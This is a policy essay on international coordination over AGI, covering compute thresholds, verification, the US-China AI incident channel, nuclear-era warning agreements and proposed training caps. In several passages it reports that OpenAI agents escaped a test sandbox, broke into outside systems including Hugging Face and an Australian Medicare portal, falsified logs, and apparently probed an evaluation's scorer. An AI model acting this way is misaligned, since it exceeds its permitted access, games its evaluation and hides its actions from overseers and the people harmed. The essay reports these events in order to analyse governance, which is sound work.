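# Open research questions on coordination among states over artificial general intelligence

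## What states might agree on, and the terms needed to follow the research

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches skilled humans across most intellectual work. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in all important intellectual tasks. Coordination among states over such systems covers any joint government effort to monitor, slow or restrict their development. Proposals range from a hotline for emergency warnings to a worldwide ban. No treaty yet limits how capable an AI system may become, though the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on AI risks.

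A head of government deciding whether to propose a joint limit on AI needs to consider more than how worried she is about the technology. She has to know what the limit would cover, at what threshold it would apply, whether another state could break it in secret, and how soon anyone would notice. She also has to know whether her country would be better off inside the agreement than outside, and whether that would still be true once one side had pulled ahead. Someone would have to decide what happens immediately after a suspected breach and revise the limit as the technology changes.

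The least demanding measure states might agree on is a promise that the government concerned will warn the others when an AI system escapes its operators' control or does serious damage. Shared testing practice would be slightly more demanding, since developers in different countries would have to test their models in comparable ways. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr, in a commentary summarized in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), want countries such as India, Japan and Brazil to pool testing facilities and set up a common system for reporting incidents. Joint testing commitments have a partial precedent. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, points out that American and Chinese companies both signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024.

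Disclosure of compute, the computing capacity used to build or run AI, is the first step that would require a state to reveal information it may want to keep secret. Each state would report how many AI chips it has and where they are. Some may be in military facilities, a difficulty that Barnett and Scher (2025) raise in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. A cap on training goes further and forbids building models above some size. A timed pause stops work on frontier models, those at or near the highest capability reached so far, for a fixed period, while an indefinite halt has no end date. Barnett and Scher envision a pause of months to years, followed by a moratorium that could last decades or centuries.

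A more drastic measure can be easier to check than a milder one. If a state promises to switch off its large data centres, a rival can look for their heat and power use from outside. But the rival has to find out what is going on inside if the state has only promised never to use them for one forbidden kind of research. IFP concludes from this that governments wanting a reliable agreement today would probably have to rely on mass inspections or shut data centres down, so that "pacing" AI "could become a euphemism for pausing it". An adviser who prefers a moderate measure may find that the tools available in 2026 support only the lightest and the most drastic ones.

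States also have to choose between slowing the building of models and slowing only their release. An opinion piece, Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026), argues for slowing release alone, as with medicines. Laboratories may experiment with dangerous compounds, but no drug reaches the pharmacy untested. However, a model can do harm before anyone releases it. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A rule about release would not have applied to those models, because they were unreleased.

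### Chips, FLOP and weights

Most of these measures, from disclosure upwards, depend on counting compute. Developers train and run their models on specialised chips in data centres. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it performs per second, and a finished piece of work is measured in total FLOP. Because data centres hold many kinds of chips, analysts compare them by converting their capacity into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip.

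Training is the work that produces or improves a model; inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. To see how chips and days turn into a total, take a training run on 20,000 chips. Assume that each chip could perform 10^15 operations a second flat out, and that 40% of that capacity goes into useful work (round figures, chosen for the arithmetic). Together the chips deliver

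20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

Ninety days hold about 7.8 million seconds, so the run comes to

8 × 10^18 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which the parties forbid, license or monitor an activity. If a set of chips performs a given amount of computation in 90 days, twice as many would take 45 days, and a tenth as many would take about two and a half years. To tell whether the chips' owner has stayed below the threshold, an inspector therefore needs to know how many chips there are, how long they ran and what they were running.

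Thresholds also become outdated, because algorithmic progress produces better methods that reach the same capability with less compute. IFP thinks training compute efficiency may be rising at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP to reach this year would take 6.2 × 10^24 next year, which is the output of 2,000 chips running for ninety days.

A training run produces weights, the numbers that make up the model, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. IFP judges that well-resourced state-backed thieves can already steal weights and that AI companies cannot prevent it. If so, a thief can get a trained model without performing any of the training operations. A cap on large training runs also does not restrict existing models. Barnett and Scher ask how much further training would make one of these models dangerous, because if little is needed, the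 cap's threshold has to be very low.

Chips are still the obvious place to start. Barnett and Scher give four reasons: advanced training needs large numbers of chips, large numbers are hard to hide, anyone can count them, and the chip supply chain is concentrated. They add that these conditions may not last, since countries could build their own chip industries and developers could learn to spread a training run over many sites.

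### Why "AGI" makes poor treaty text

An agreement that "no party shall develop AGI" would need to define AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) reports that about 80 people from government, industry and research could not agree on a definition when they met at the US Capitol in September 2025 to discuss AGI's implications for security. One speaker defined it as general mental labour available on demand, like millions of programmers limited only by compute. Another defined it by its strategic effect, as a "deception machine" that leaves governments and armies permanently uncertain. A third defined it as a system that can "automate the process of automation" by greatly speeding up AI research.

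Suppose a system does AI research brilliantly but is bad at deceiving people, and costs so much to run that its owner can afford only a few hundred copies. Under the third definition, the owner has broken the treaty. Under the second, it has not. Under the first, it has not broken the treaty yet, but would do so by buying more chips, even if the model stayed the same. A state accused of a breach could cite one definition in its defence, and its accuser could cite another that is equally respectable. The US government has added to the difficulty since September 2026 by using "super intelligence" as a name for advanced AI in general.

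The participants' remedy was to drop the label and write down capabilities that matter for security, such as automating research and development or working alone for long stretches. That is better, though it moves the difficulty into measurement. The same participants thought that existing benchmarks are poor guides to those capabilities. The wording can slip, too. IFP uses "automated AI R&D" for any use of AI that speeds up AI research, which the leading companies already practise, and keeps "fully automated" for research that AI systems run from end to end. A treaty that confused the two would put its signatories in breach on the first day. (The Federation's account is a digest of a private conversation, so it shows that informed people disagree. It cannot show how many hold which view.)

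### Which questions are decisive

A research question is decisive for the adviser if a different answer would change what she recommends. Most interesting questions are not decisive, and whether one is depends on the measure she is considering. For example, when AGI might arrive matters a great deal for a cap that relies on monitoring devices nobody has finished building, but hardly matters for an incident warning line, which is cheap enough to set up in any case.

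Verification is the set of methods one party uses to gain justified confidence that another is keeping the rules. Verifying declared compute, which a state has reported, is a different task from verifying undeclared compute, which it has not. Suppose a state could hide the 20,000 chips for ninety days. It could then attempt a breakout, a secret or sudden advance beyond the agreed limits, and the cap would constrain only the states that complied. If its rivals could find the site within a few weeks by national technical means, such as their own satellites, they might still be within the response window, the period in which they could act before the advance became decisive. The adviser could defend the cap if detection came comfortably within that window, but should otherwise advise against the cap or recommend a different one.

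The longest list of candidate questions is Barnett and Scher's May 2025 catalogue, which has about 400. Both work on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about advanced AI for many years. The questions they mark as especially important, together with their sub-questions, make up about 40% of the list. Some questions are close to ready-made projects, such as how many AI chips a government could not quickly locate. Others, they say, are still a step or two away from anything a researcher could start on.

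Barnett and Scher sort the questions by four scenarios. In "Light-Touch", private companies carry on with little interference. In the "US National Project", the American government races to build superintelligence and gain control over AI worldwide. In "Threat of Sabotage", rival states hold each other back by threatening to wreck each other's projects. In "Off Switch and Halt", states first build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and later use them. For each scenario, they rate the level of each danger, including "bad lock-in", in which harmful values or a harmful regime become permanent.

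| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The authors want the halt, expect the present course to end in human extinction, and call the other three strategies "reckless and dangerous". The ratings are their own judgement, based mainly on the descriptions of the scenarios. The comparison looks a little unfair because the top row seems to describe a halt that works, while a government can only choose to attempt one. An attempt might collapse halfway or need force against a state that refuses to join, and the risk of war would then not be "low". The authors list "difficult to implement" among the drawbacks, but the four ratings do not reflect it.

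This objection does not undermine the catalogue, because questions such as how long it takes to build a covert data centre are the same whether someone puts the chance of extinction at 1% or 90%.

### Who is asking for this now

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies appealed to the US government in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement with 1,386 signatories, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic, Dario Amodei. The signatories think that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, they ask Washington to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing frontier development, but they do not ask it to use those tools. Nolan (2026),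 in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the request as one for tools to slow development "if it ever becomes necessary".

The meaning of "pacing" is less clear. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* takes it to mean controlling when AIs above a given capability level are created. IFP takes it to mean limiting the speed of automated research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. By November he was proposing legislation. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, it would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a model may build its successor without human involvement, and would let regulators block training above certain capability thresholds where safeguards are lacking. A state could accept one of these measures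 and reject the others.

IFP has done the most useful work on the letter because it tests each part of the signatories' argument separately. It finds real but uncertain support for the claim that full automation is close. In one project on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement in performance, compared with 23% for two human researchers in a similar time. It is less clear whether partial automation has sped up AI progress as a whole. Anthropic's own benchmarking suggests that it has, while Epoch AI, an independent research organisation, showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. IFP acknowledges that it has mostly qualitative arguments for judging whether automation would be dangerous. It finds the third claim, that the option to pace is a good response, impossible to judge until somebody specifies what pacing involves.

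So it offers its own version, in if-then form. Governments and companies would first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, it would have incentives to move chips and staff from that research to safety work or to spreading existing AI. Capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today. Governments should find this easier to accept than a halt, but it is much harder to verify, because an outsider would have to distinguish between kinds of research in the same building.

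Chinese negotiators would notice a tension in IFP's programme. Of its 23 recommendations, seven aim to extend the American lead, partly through tighter controls on chips and the machines that make them, and two concern cooperation with other countries. IFP defends this by arguing that a lead provides time and bargaining power. Observer notes that China has already voiced concern that American calls for a slowdown are a coordinated effort to stop it catching up.

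The recommendations on verification are easier to accept, whatever one thinks of the rest. IFP recommends prize competitions in which teams try to cheat on mock agreements, a pilot data centre whose workloads outsiders can check, and a consortium of government and industry to build prototypes. It estimates that, even on an optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical verification of AI. An adviser who might recommend a cap in two years would have to ask for the verification tools now, before knowing whether she wants the cap.

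## Warning another state about an AI incident

An incident warning line needs none of the verification tools that IFP wants governments to build. A state that joins one promises to report incidents but doesn't have to change anything else it does. A warning line is also the joint measure on which the United States and China have made the most progress, so there is a text to examine, though it is very short.

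### What Washington and Beijing agreed

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The proposal did not cover chip export controls (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Within a week, Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington and each government published its own account of a deal. The White House fact sheet announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a communication channel for SI incidents (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the same points but uses "AI" instead of "SI". According to the White House, both leaders agreed to the new term. China's foreign ministry said only that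 it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

Neither government committed to slowing development, and the fact sheet does not define an incident. Bessent's original proposal was narrower, since Stan describes it as covering incidents that count as national security threats. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), on 10 November Bessent described a direct channel for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents. Limiting the channel to serious incidents brings it slightly closer to his original proposal. He also expected the two sides to compare how they test models before release, and said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

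According to the Chinese commerce ministry's account in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first session during trade talks between 20 and 23 September, which is why both governments wrote of a "next" exchange. The two men lead the AI dialogue because they lead the trade talks, which are part of the same consultation mechanism.

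The United States and China want different things from their AI dialogue. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the same dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI governance and wanted the United Nations at its centre, according to Yeni Safak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. A warning line can work despite this disagreement, because the two governments don't have to agree on who should govern AI before one tells the other about a break-in.

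Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The Chinese readout promised greater cooperation on AI, though The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start "without a human being involved", as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how this would work or how anyone would monitor it. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), did not say what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate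 them.

None of these announcements defined an incident or identified who would answer the line. The follow-up exchange might do so, but it had not taken place as of 21 November. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese daily UDN, gave the date of the exchange as 27 November, eight days after the leaders met.

### From the company to the other capital

Suppose an American company's AI agent, a program that carries out tasks online by itself, breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers and shuts them down. For China to receive a useful warning, the company must notice the incident, tell the US government, and persuade officials that it is serious enough to report. The US government must then send the warning and deal with China's reply.

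It can be hard for a developer to notice that its own AI has caused an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their testing environment, and one of their targets was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. OpenAI established that its own agents were probably responsible only on the 20th, four days after that disclosure, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

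If the intrusion had hit the Chinese hospital instead of Hugging Face, Chinese investigators would have been dealing with it for at least four days while Washington had nothing to report. If Beijing had asked on the 16th whether an American system was involved, the truthful answer would have been that nobody knew of one, and a government that had ordered the attack would have said the same. A duty to warn would not help at this point. Beijing would need a right to ask and a promise that Washington would search American companies and report back.

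Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Existing rules set different deadlines. California's Senate Bill 53, signed in 2025, gives developers of frontier models 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The 15-day report goes to a California state office, so the federal government might not hear about the incident. China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, which took effect in November 2025, give most network operators four hours to report the more serious cases. Beijing could therefore learn of an intrusion within hours, then wait two weeks for the American company to report it.

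The Australian case was slower still. An OpenAI agent accessed a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026, and the Australian government received a report of it 84 days later, on 10 September. It is unclear from the dates whether the event was noticed late, which better monitoring would help prevent, or reported late after it was noticed, which a legal deadline would help prevent. If a treaty's reporting deadline ran only from discovery, a company that never looked for incidents would never breach it. A safer treaty would set two deadlines, one running from discovery and a longer one running from the event itself, after which the state would have to explain the delay.

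Officials then have to decide whether the event meets the threshold for a warning. Stephen Wu, who founded an investment fund, asks in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether an "incident" means a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. The specialists who spoke to VOA would set different thresholds. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in the US or China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a hospital shutdown. The Hugging Face attack meets Triolo's test and probably fails Chan's. The Medicare case does not meet Triolo's test because Australia is not one of the two countries. It would have met that test if the agent had opened a Chinese health portal, even if no patient had been harmed.

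Triolo's lower threshold looks better for a first agreement. An official can apply it quickly because it depends on whether unauthorised access occurred, while economic harm may take months to estimate. It would also give two bureaucracies routine notices to exchange, and doing this every month would make them more likely to handle an alarming one well. But if agents break into computers constantly, an important notice could get lost among the rest. Counting the incidents each threshold would have caught in 2026 would help to settle this. If Triolo's would have caught a few hundred a week, that would be a good reason to prefer Chan's.

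The deadline for warning another state could depend on whether the AI agents are still running. A government should report an intrusion in progress within hours, even if it understands little about it, because the other state can still disconnect machines. It can take a few days to gather facts first if the intrusion is over.

### Sending the notice, and believing it

The two counterparts named so far are a treasury secretary and a vice premier, neither of whom is likely to monitor technical systems around the clock. Triolo thinks the function would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, told VOA that if an incident touched nuclear command systems, word should quickly reach both leaders. So the arrangement needs a duty desk and a rule for when to wake the president. It should also outlast the officials now in post. Trump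 recently replaced the White House's cyber director after a run of technical outages, KJZZ reports.

To help the victim, a notice must include details it can use, such as the addresses the agents are working from and the passwords they have taken. It need not name the model or describe how the company trained it. A rival would still learn something about what American agents can do from a list of stolen passwords. Triolo expects that how long the channel lasts will depend on how it protects sensitive information. The July case suggests that this worry may be a little exaggerated. OpenAI and outside investigators published reports on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack, so withholding those facts from China in July would have protected them only until then.

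A bigger obstacle is that the recipient could use a notice against its sender. The Straits Times reports that after Shenzhen, Bessent argued that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A Chinese official deciding whether to report a runaway Chinese agent would have to expect the United States to cite the report when it next argues for chip controls. An American official would worry about claims for damages. The two sides could agree that a notice admits no fault and that neither will publish it without consent. That agreement would take little effort and be worth having, but the recipient would still know what the notice contained.

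Once the other state replies, each side has to decide whether to believe the other. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asks how Beijing or Washington would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway" if agents had got into sensitive infrastructure. Logs are the natural evidence, but the agents in July tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA. A reassuring explanation took six weeks: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, judged in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

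The sender could offer faster evidence by announcing that it will cut off the agents at two o'clock, so that the victim can watch whether the traffic stops then. This would show that the sender controls the machines, but so would a state that had ordered the attack, and such a state might use the line to pass the attack off as an accident. The shutdown would therefore limit the damage more than it would remove the suspicion.

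### What older warning systems suggest

Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some have likened the new channel to a Cold War "red telephone". The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow was a pair of teleprinter circuits. The two governments set it up after the Cuban missile crisis, when messages between the leaders had taken hours to arrive. They first used it in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that the US aircraft heading for the area were going to investigate. Soviet forces could see the aircraft but not why they were there, so the message gave them information they needed. They could also check the message by watching where the planes went, which a state cannot do with an intruding AI agent.

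The US-Soviet accidents agreement of 1971 added a duty to report, which the hotline lacked, and it is the closest model for the missing AI text. Each side must notify the other immediately of an "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. The word "unexplained" is useful because it means notice is due before anyone has found the cause. Such a duty would have covered the days before 20 July. The side whose weapon is involved must also try to make it harmless. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, either side may request information, a right that Beijing lacked in the hospital example. The agreement's subject was easier than AI, however, because both governments knew what a nuclear detonation was.

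The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident followed the Chernobyl disaster, which Swedish monitors detected before Moscow admitted it. It answers several of the questions that the US-China channel leaves open:

| Question | 1986 convention | US-China channel, as announced |
|---|---|---|
| What counts? | An accident whose radioactive release may cross a border and matter for another state's safety | Undefined |
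| How fast? | "Forthwith" | No deadline |
| Who answers? | A named contact point, available at all times | No duty desk named |
| What may the sender protect? | Information it gives in confidence | No stated rule |

The convention also covers any member state that the release might affect, so a country in Australia's position would get a notice. China and the United States both belong to it, which makes it hard for either to call such terms unacceptable in principle. But the convention has not always produced a warning. In autumn 2017, monitors across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, and the evidence pointed to Russia, which denied that there had been an accident. Other countries can at least detect fallout with their own instruments. If an AI agent covers its tracks, a government that stays silent may have much less reason to fear being found out.

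All three agreements assume that the other state will answer. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled talks between theatre commanders, defence policy talks and meetings on military safety at sea. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two presidents agreed to restore the military talks only in November 2023. The channels closed because relations were bad, which is when they would have been most useful. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed in September 2026 to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. Like the three agreements, a memorandum cannot compel either state to answer.

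This makes the AI channel's place inside the trade talks a weakness. Washington tightened its chip controls on 16 November, three days before the leaders met, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The trade truce runs out in January. If Beijing leaves the trade mechanism, the people who run the AI channel will leave too. An adviser should want the duty desk moved to technical agencies on both sides, with its own staff and regular test messages, so that closing it takes a separate decision. She could then ask for an unannounced drill that simulates a break-in during a trade dispute. If nobody in the other capital replies within the time the agreement allows, she should plan for a crisis without the line and value it for explaining small accidents in calm periods.

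## What an agreement should limit

A warning line doesn't restrict what states build. A government that wants more than warnings has to choose what to limit. It could limit the computation in a training run, the computing speed anyone may own, the measured abilities of a model, its deployment, or the use of AI to do AI research. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists all but the last among the claims that states might want to check about one another. The options most closely tied to the danger are also the hardest to check.

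### Capability, deployment and automated research

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a complete treaty that limits computation. They would have preferred to limit capability, since a model is dangerous for what it can do, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before someone trains it. A ban on models that can design a pathogen would therefore take effect only once such a model existed, when a thief could already copy its weights.

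Testing a model's abilities is also difficult. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think the science of evaluation is still in its early stages and add that an inspector has to be sure the model being tested is the one in use. A model may also score poorly only because the testers did not know how to draw out the ability.

Tests work better for deciding whether to pause a training run that inspectors are already monitoring. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, developers hand over checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), and the inspectorate can pause the run if a checkpoint shows worrying abilities. A separate rule still has to determine which runs are inspected.

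A treaty could also set stricter rules for more capable systems. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) rates systems on autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system that is weak in all three faces no requirements. One that is strong in only one needs no permission for training, though its developer may have to make a safety case before deploying it. A narrow tool that reads X-rays very well could therefore be trained without permission. The scheme would still need a way to measure whether a system is strong in each respect.

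A limit on deployment applies at the point where most people encounter a model, and anyone can see a public release. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the domestic version of this debate, in which some advocate regulating uses so that developers stay free to experiment, and others advocate regulating models to spare users the burden. Between states, private use is the larger difficulty, because an army can run a model in its own data centre without releasing it. To check how a state uses a model, inspectors would have to know about every running copy, which Scher and Thiergart consider difficult. One of the more promising approaches they describe is to lock the weights inside a closely monitored data centre, but this doesn't help with a model whose weights anyone can download.

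A limit on automated AI research would address the feedback loop that worried the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*. It would not cover a model that became dangerous through size alone, with humans doing all the research. Automated research is also hard to measure. A treaty could count hours of agent labour, experiments, or lines of code, and each would give a different result. Compliance would be hard to verify from outside, because an AI writing code for an AI laboratory looks much like one writing code for a bank.

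### Operations and chips

A developer can estimate a training run's total FLOP in advance, so a treaty that limits FLOP can forbid the run before the model exists. Larger runs also tend to produce more capable models. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement presumes that any unauthorised AI development in breach of its training limits is aimed at superintelligence, so the parties don't have to agree on what superintelligence is.

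A developer can easily count the operations used to train a model, but a foreign inspector can only infer the number. The count also does not reflect better methods, better data or whatever the owner does with the model after training.

FLOP/s tracks how fast an owner could train or run models. It is the easiest quantity to measure because chips are physical objects, but it does not show what the chips are doing. Its main use is to make a training cap enforceable. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, need around a week to perform 10^22 FLOP. At that pace, 10^24 FLOP would take them about two years. If every larger cluster is under monitoring, a cheat who stays at one small site has to be very patient. (Whether anyone could find 16 hidden chips is another matter.)

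Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements and found four that commit to numbers:

| Proposal | Bans training runs above | Licenses or monitors runs above | Bans computing speed above | Licenses or monitors speed above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | None | 16 H100-equivalents (1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s) |
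| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s |

The loosest training cap is a thousand times the strictest. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) puts total training compute at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4, 3.8 × 10^25 for Llama 3.1-405B and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. The developers reported the DeepSeek and Llama figures, while the GPT-4 and GPT-5 figures are outside estimates. A cap of 10^24 would have forbidden all four models, 10^25 would have allowed only DeepSeek-V3, and 10^27 would have allowed all four.

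The caps differ because they serve different goals. Scher and colleagues want to stop well short of danger and leave a margin in case methods improve, so they set their cap slightly below the level of models near the state of the art in August 2025. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose limits forced the signatories to scrap existing warships. Aguirre wants to hold AI at roughly human level, which allows much larger models. His cap of 10^27 FLOP is about 15 times GPT-5's estimated total. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computation used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a developer starting from GPT-5's scale would reach Aguirre's cap in about 20 months, so the cap might restrict nobody before 2027, unless some developer was already well ahead of GPT-5 in scale.

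A limit on how fast a data centre can compute also affects when a cap on training compute matters. The Miotti proposal, from the campaign group ControlAI, would require licences for data centres above 10^17 FLOP/s (about 100 H100s) and limit them to 10^19 FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s). If 40% of that capacity did useful work, a single site at the upper limit would need almost eight years to reach the training cap of 10^27 FLOP. The speed limit is therefore the tighter constraint on a single site, and the training cap matters mainly for runs that combine several sites.

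### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Suppose a dangerous capability costs C FLOP today, and better methods divide that cost by g every year. After t years it costs

C / g^t.

If the treaty's cap is T, the cost falls to the cap after log(C/T) / log(g) years. From then on, a developer can reach the capability legally. For a capability that costs 10^25 FLOP today, the results are:

| Yearly improvement in methods | Cost after one year | Cost after three years | Time to fall to a cap of 10^24 |
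|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^23 | 25 months |
| 6 times | 2 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^22 | 15 months |
| 16 times | 6 × 10^23 | 2 × 10^21 | 10 months |

After three years, in the fastest case, 16 H100s could reproduce the capability in under a week. The run would fall below even the strictest proposal's monitoring threshold, so nobody would have to report it.

Scher and colleagues judged their cap of 10^24 FLOP safe for the methods of mid-2025, but it has become less safe as methods have improved. If methods improve threefold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP in November 2026 matches one of about 4 × 10^24 in August 2025, which is roughly DeepSeek-V3's scale. If they improve tenfold a year, it matches one of almost 2 × 10^25, close to GPT-4's total. A treaty that adopted the same cap now would therefore be looser than the 2025 draft was when it was written.

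### Why the estimates disagree

Scher and colleagues use a threefold rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold, citing a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched an earlier model's capabilities with less training compute. It found that the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 per year, with a median of about 10, but warns that the method is quite unreliable because there is so little data. The 16 in the table is an illustrative fast case within that range.

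Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. The threefold figure concerns pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. A comparison of finished models also reflects better data and better training after that stage. It can overstate the efficiency of a small model that learned from a larger one if it leaves out the larger model's computation.

The gain from better algorithms also depends on the scale of training. An earlier estimate put it at 22,000-fold over a decade, or about 2.7-fold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that for models trained with only 10^16 FLOP, the gain could be as little as 20-fold, or about 1.35-fold a year. It also attributes 72% of the gain at 2023 scale, measured logarithmically, to the move from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer, which today's language models use.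 Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Because so much of the gain came from two discoveries, the ten-year average is a poor guide to the next three years.

The scale effect might help a treaty. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the improvements that matter are those in methods used at or below that scale, and these may come more slowly than at the frontier. I would not rely on the 20-fold figure, though, because 10^16 is a hundred million times smaller than 10^24.

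### Whether a cap would slow the methods too

Researchers need computation to test their ideas, so a cap on it could slow the algorithmic progress that makes the cap less effective. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the operations and hardware used in the published experiments for each. Either a limit equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a 2019 model, or a limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of these innovations.

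The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine, so a team could repeat them 250 times before reaching the 10^22 FLOP at which Scher and colleagues would start monitoring. Nine of the 36 innovations needed hardly any operations, often because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though testing them could still require many chips.

Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically. His data leave out failed experiments and much of the later work of confirming an idea at scale, so a cap might slow progress more than his count suggests. But researchers on a tight compute budget would also waste less compute, which would reduce the cap's effect. The data cover only open models and pre-training. The compute used to develop a typical innovation is also growing about 2.5-fold a year, and on that trend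 the median would reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028. By then the strictest of the four caps might begin to slow research as well as training. Scher and colleagues do not rely on this, and their draft restricts some AI research directly.

### Ways around a cap on single runs

Even if methods did not improve, a developer could obtain a more capable model without a larger training run. The simplest way is to use more compute at inference, by letting the model reason for longer or make many attempts at a problem. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a model below a training threshold might become as powerful this way as one above it. Many of these techniques reach a plateau, which for now limits how much they weaken training thresholds.

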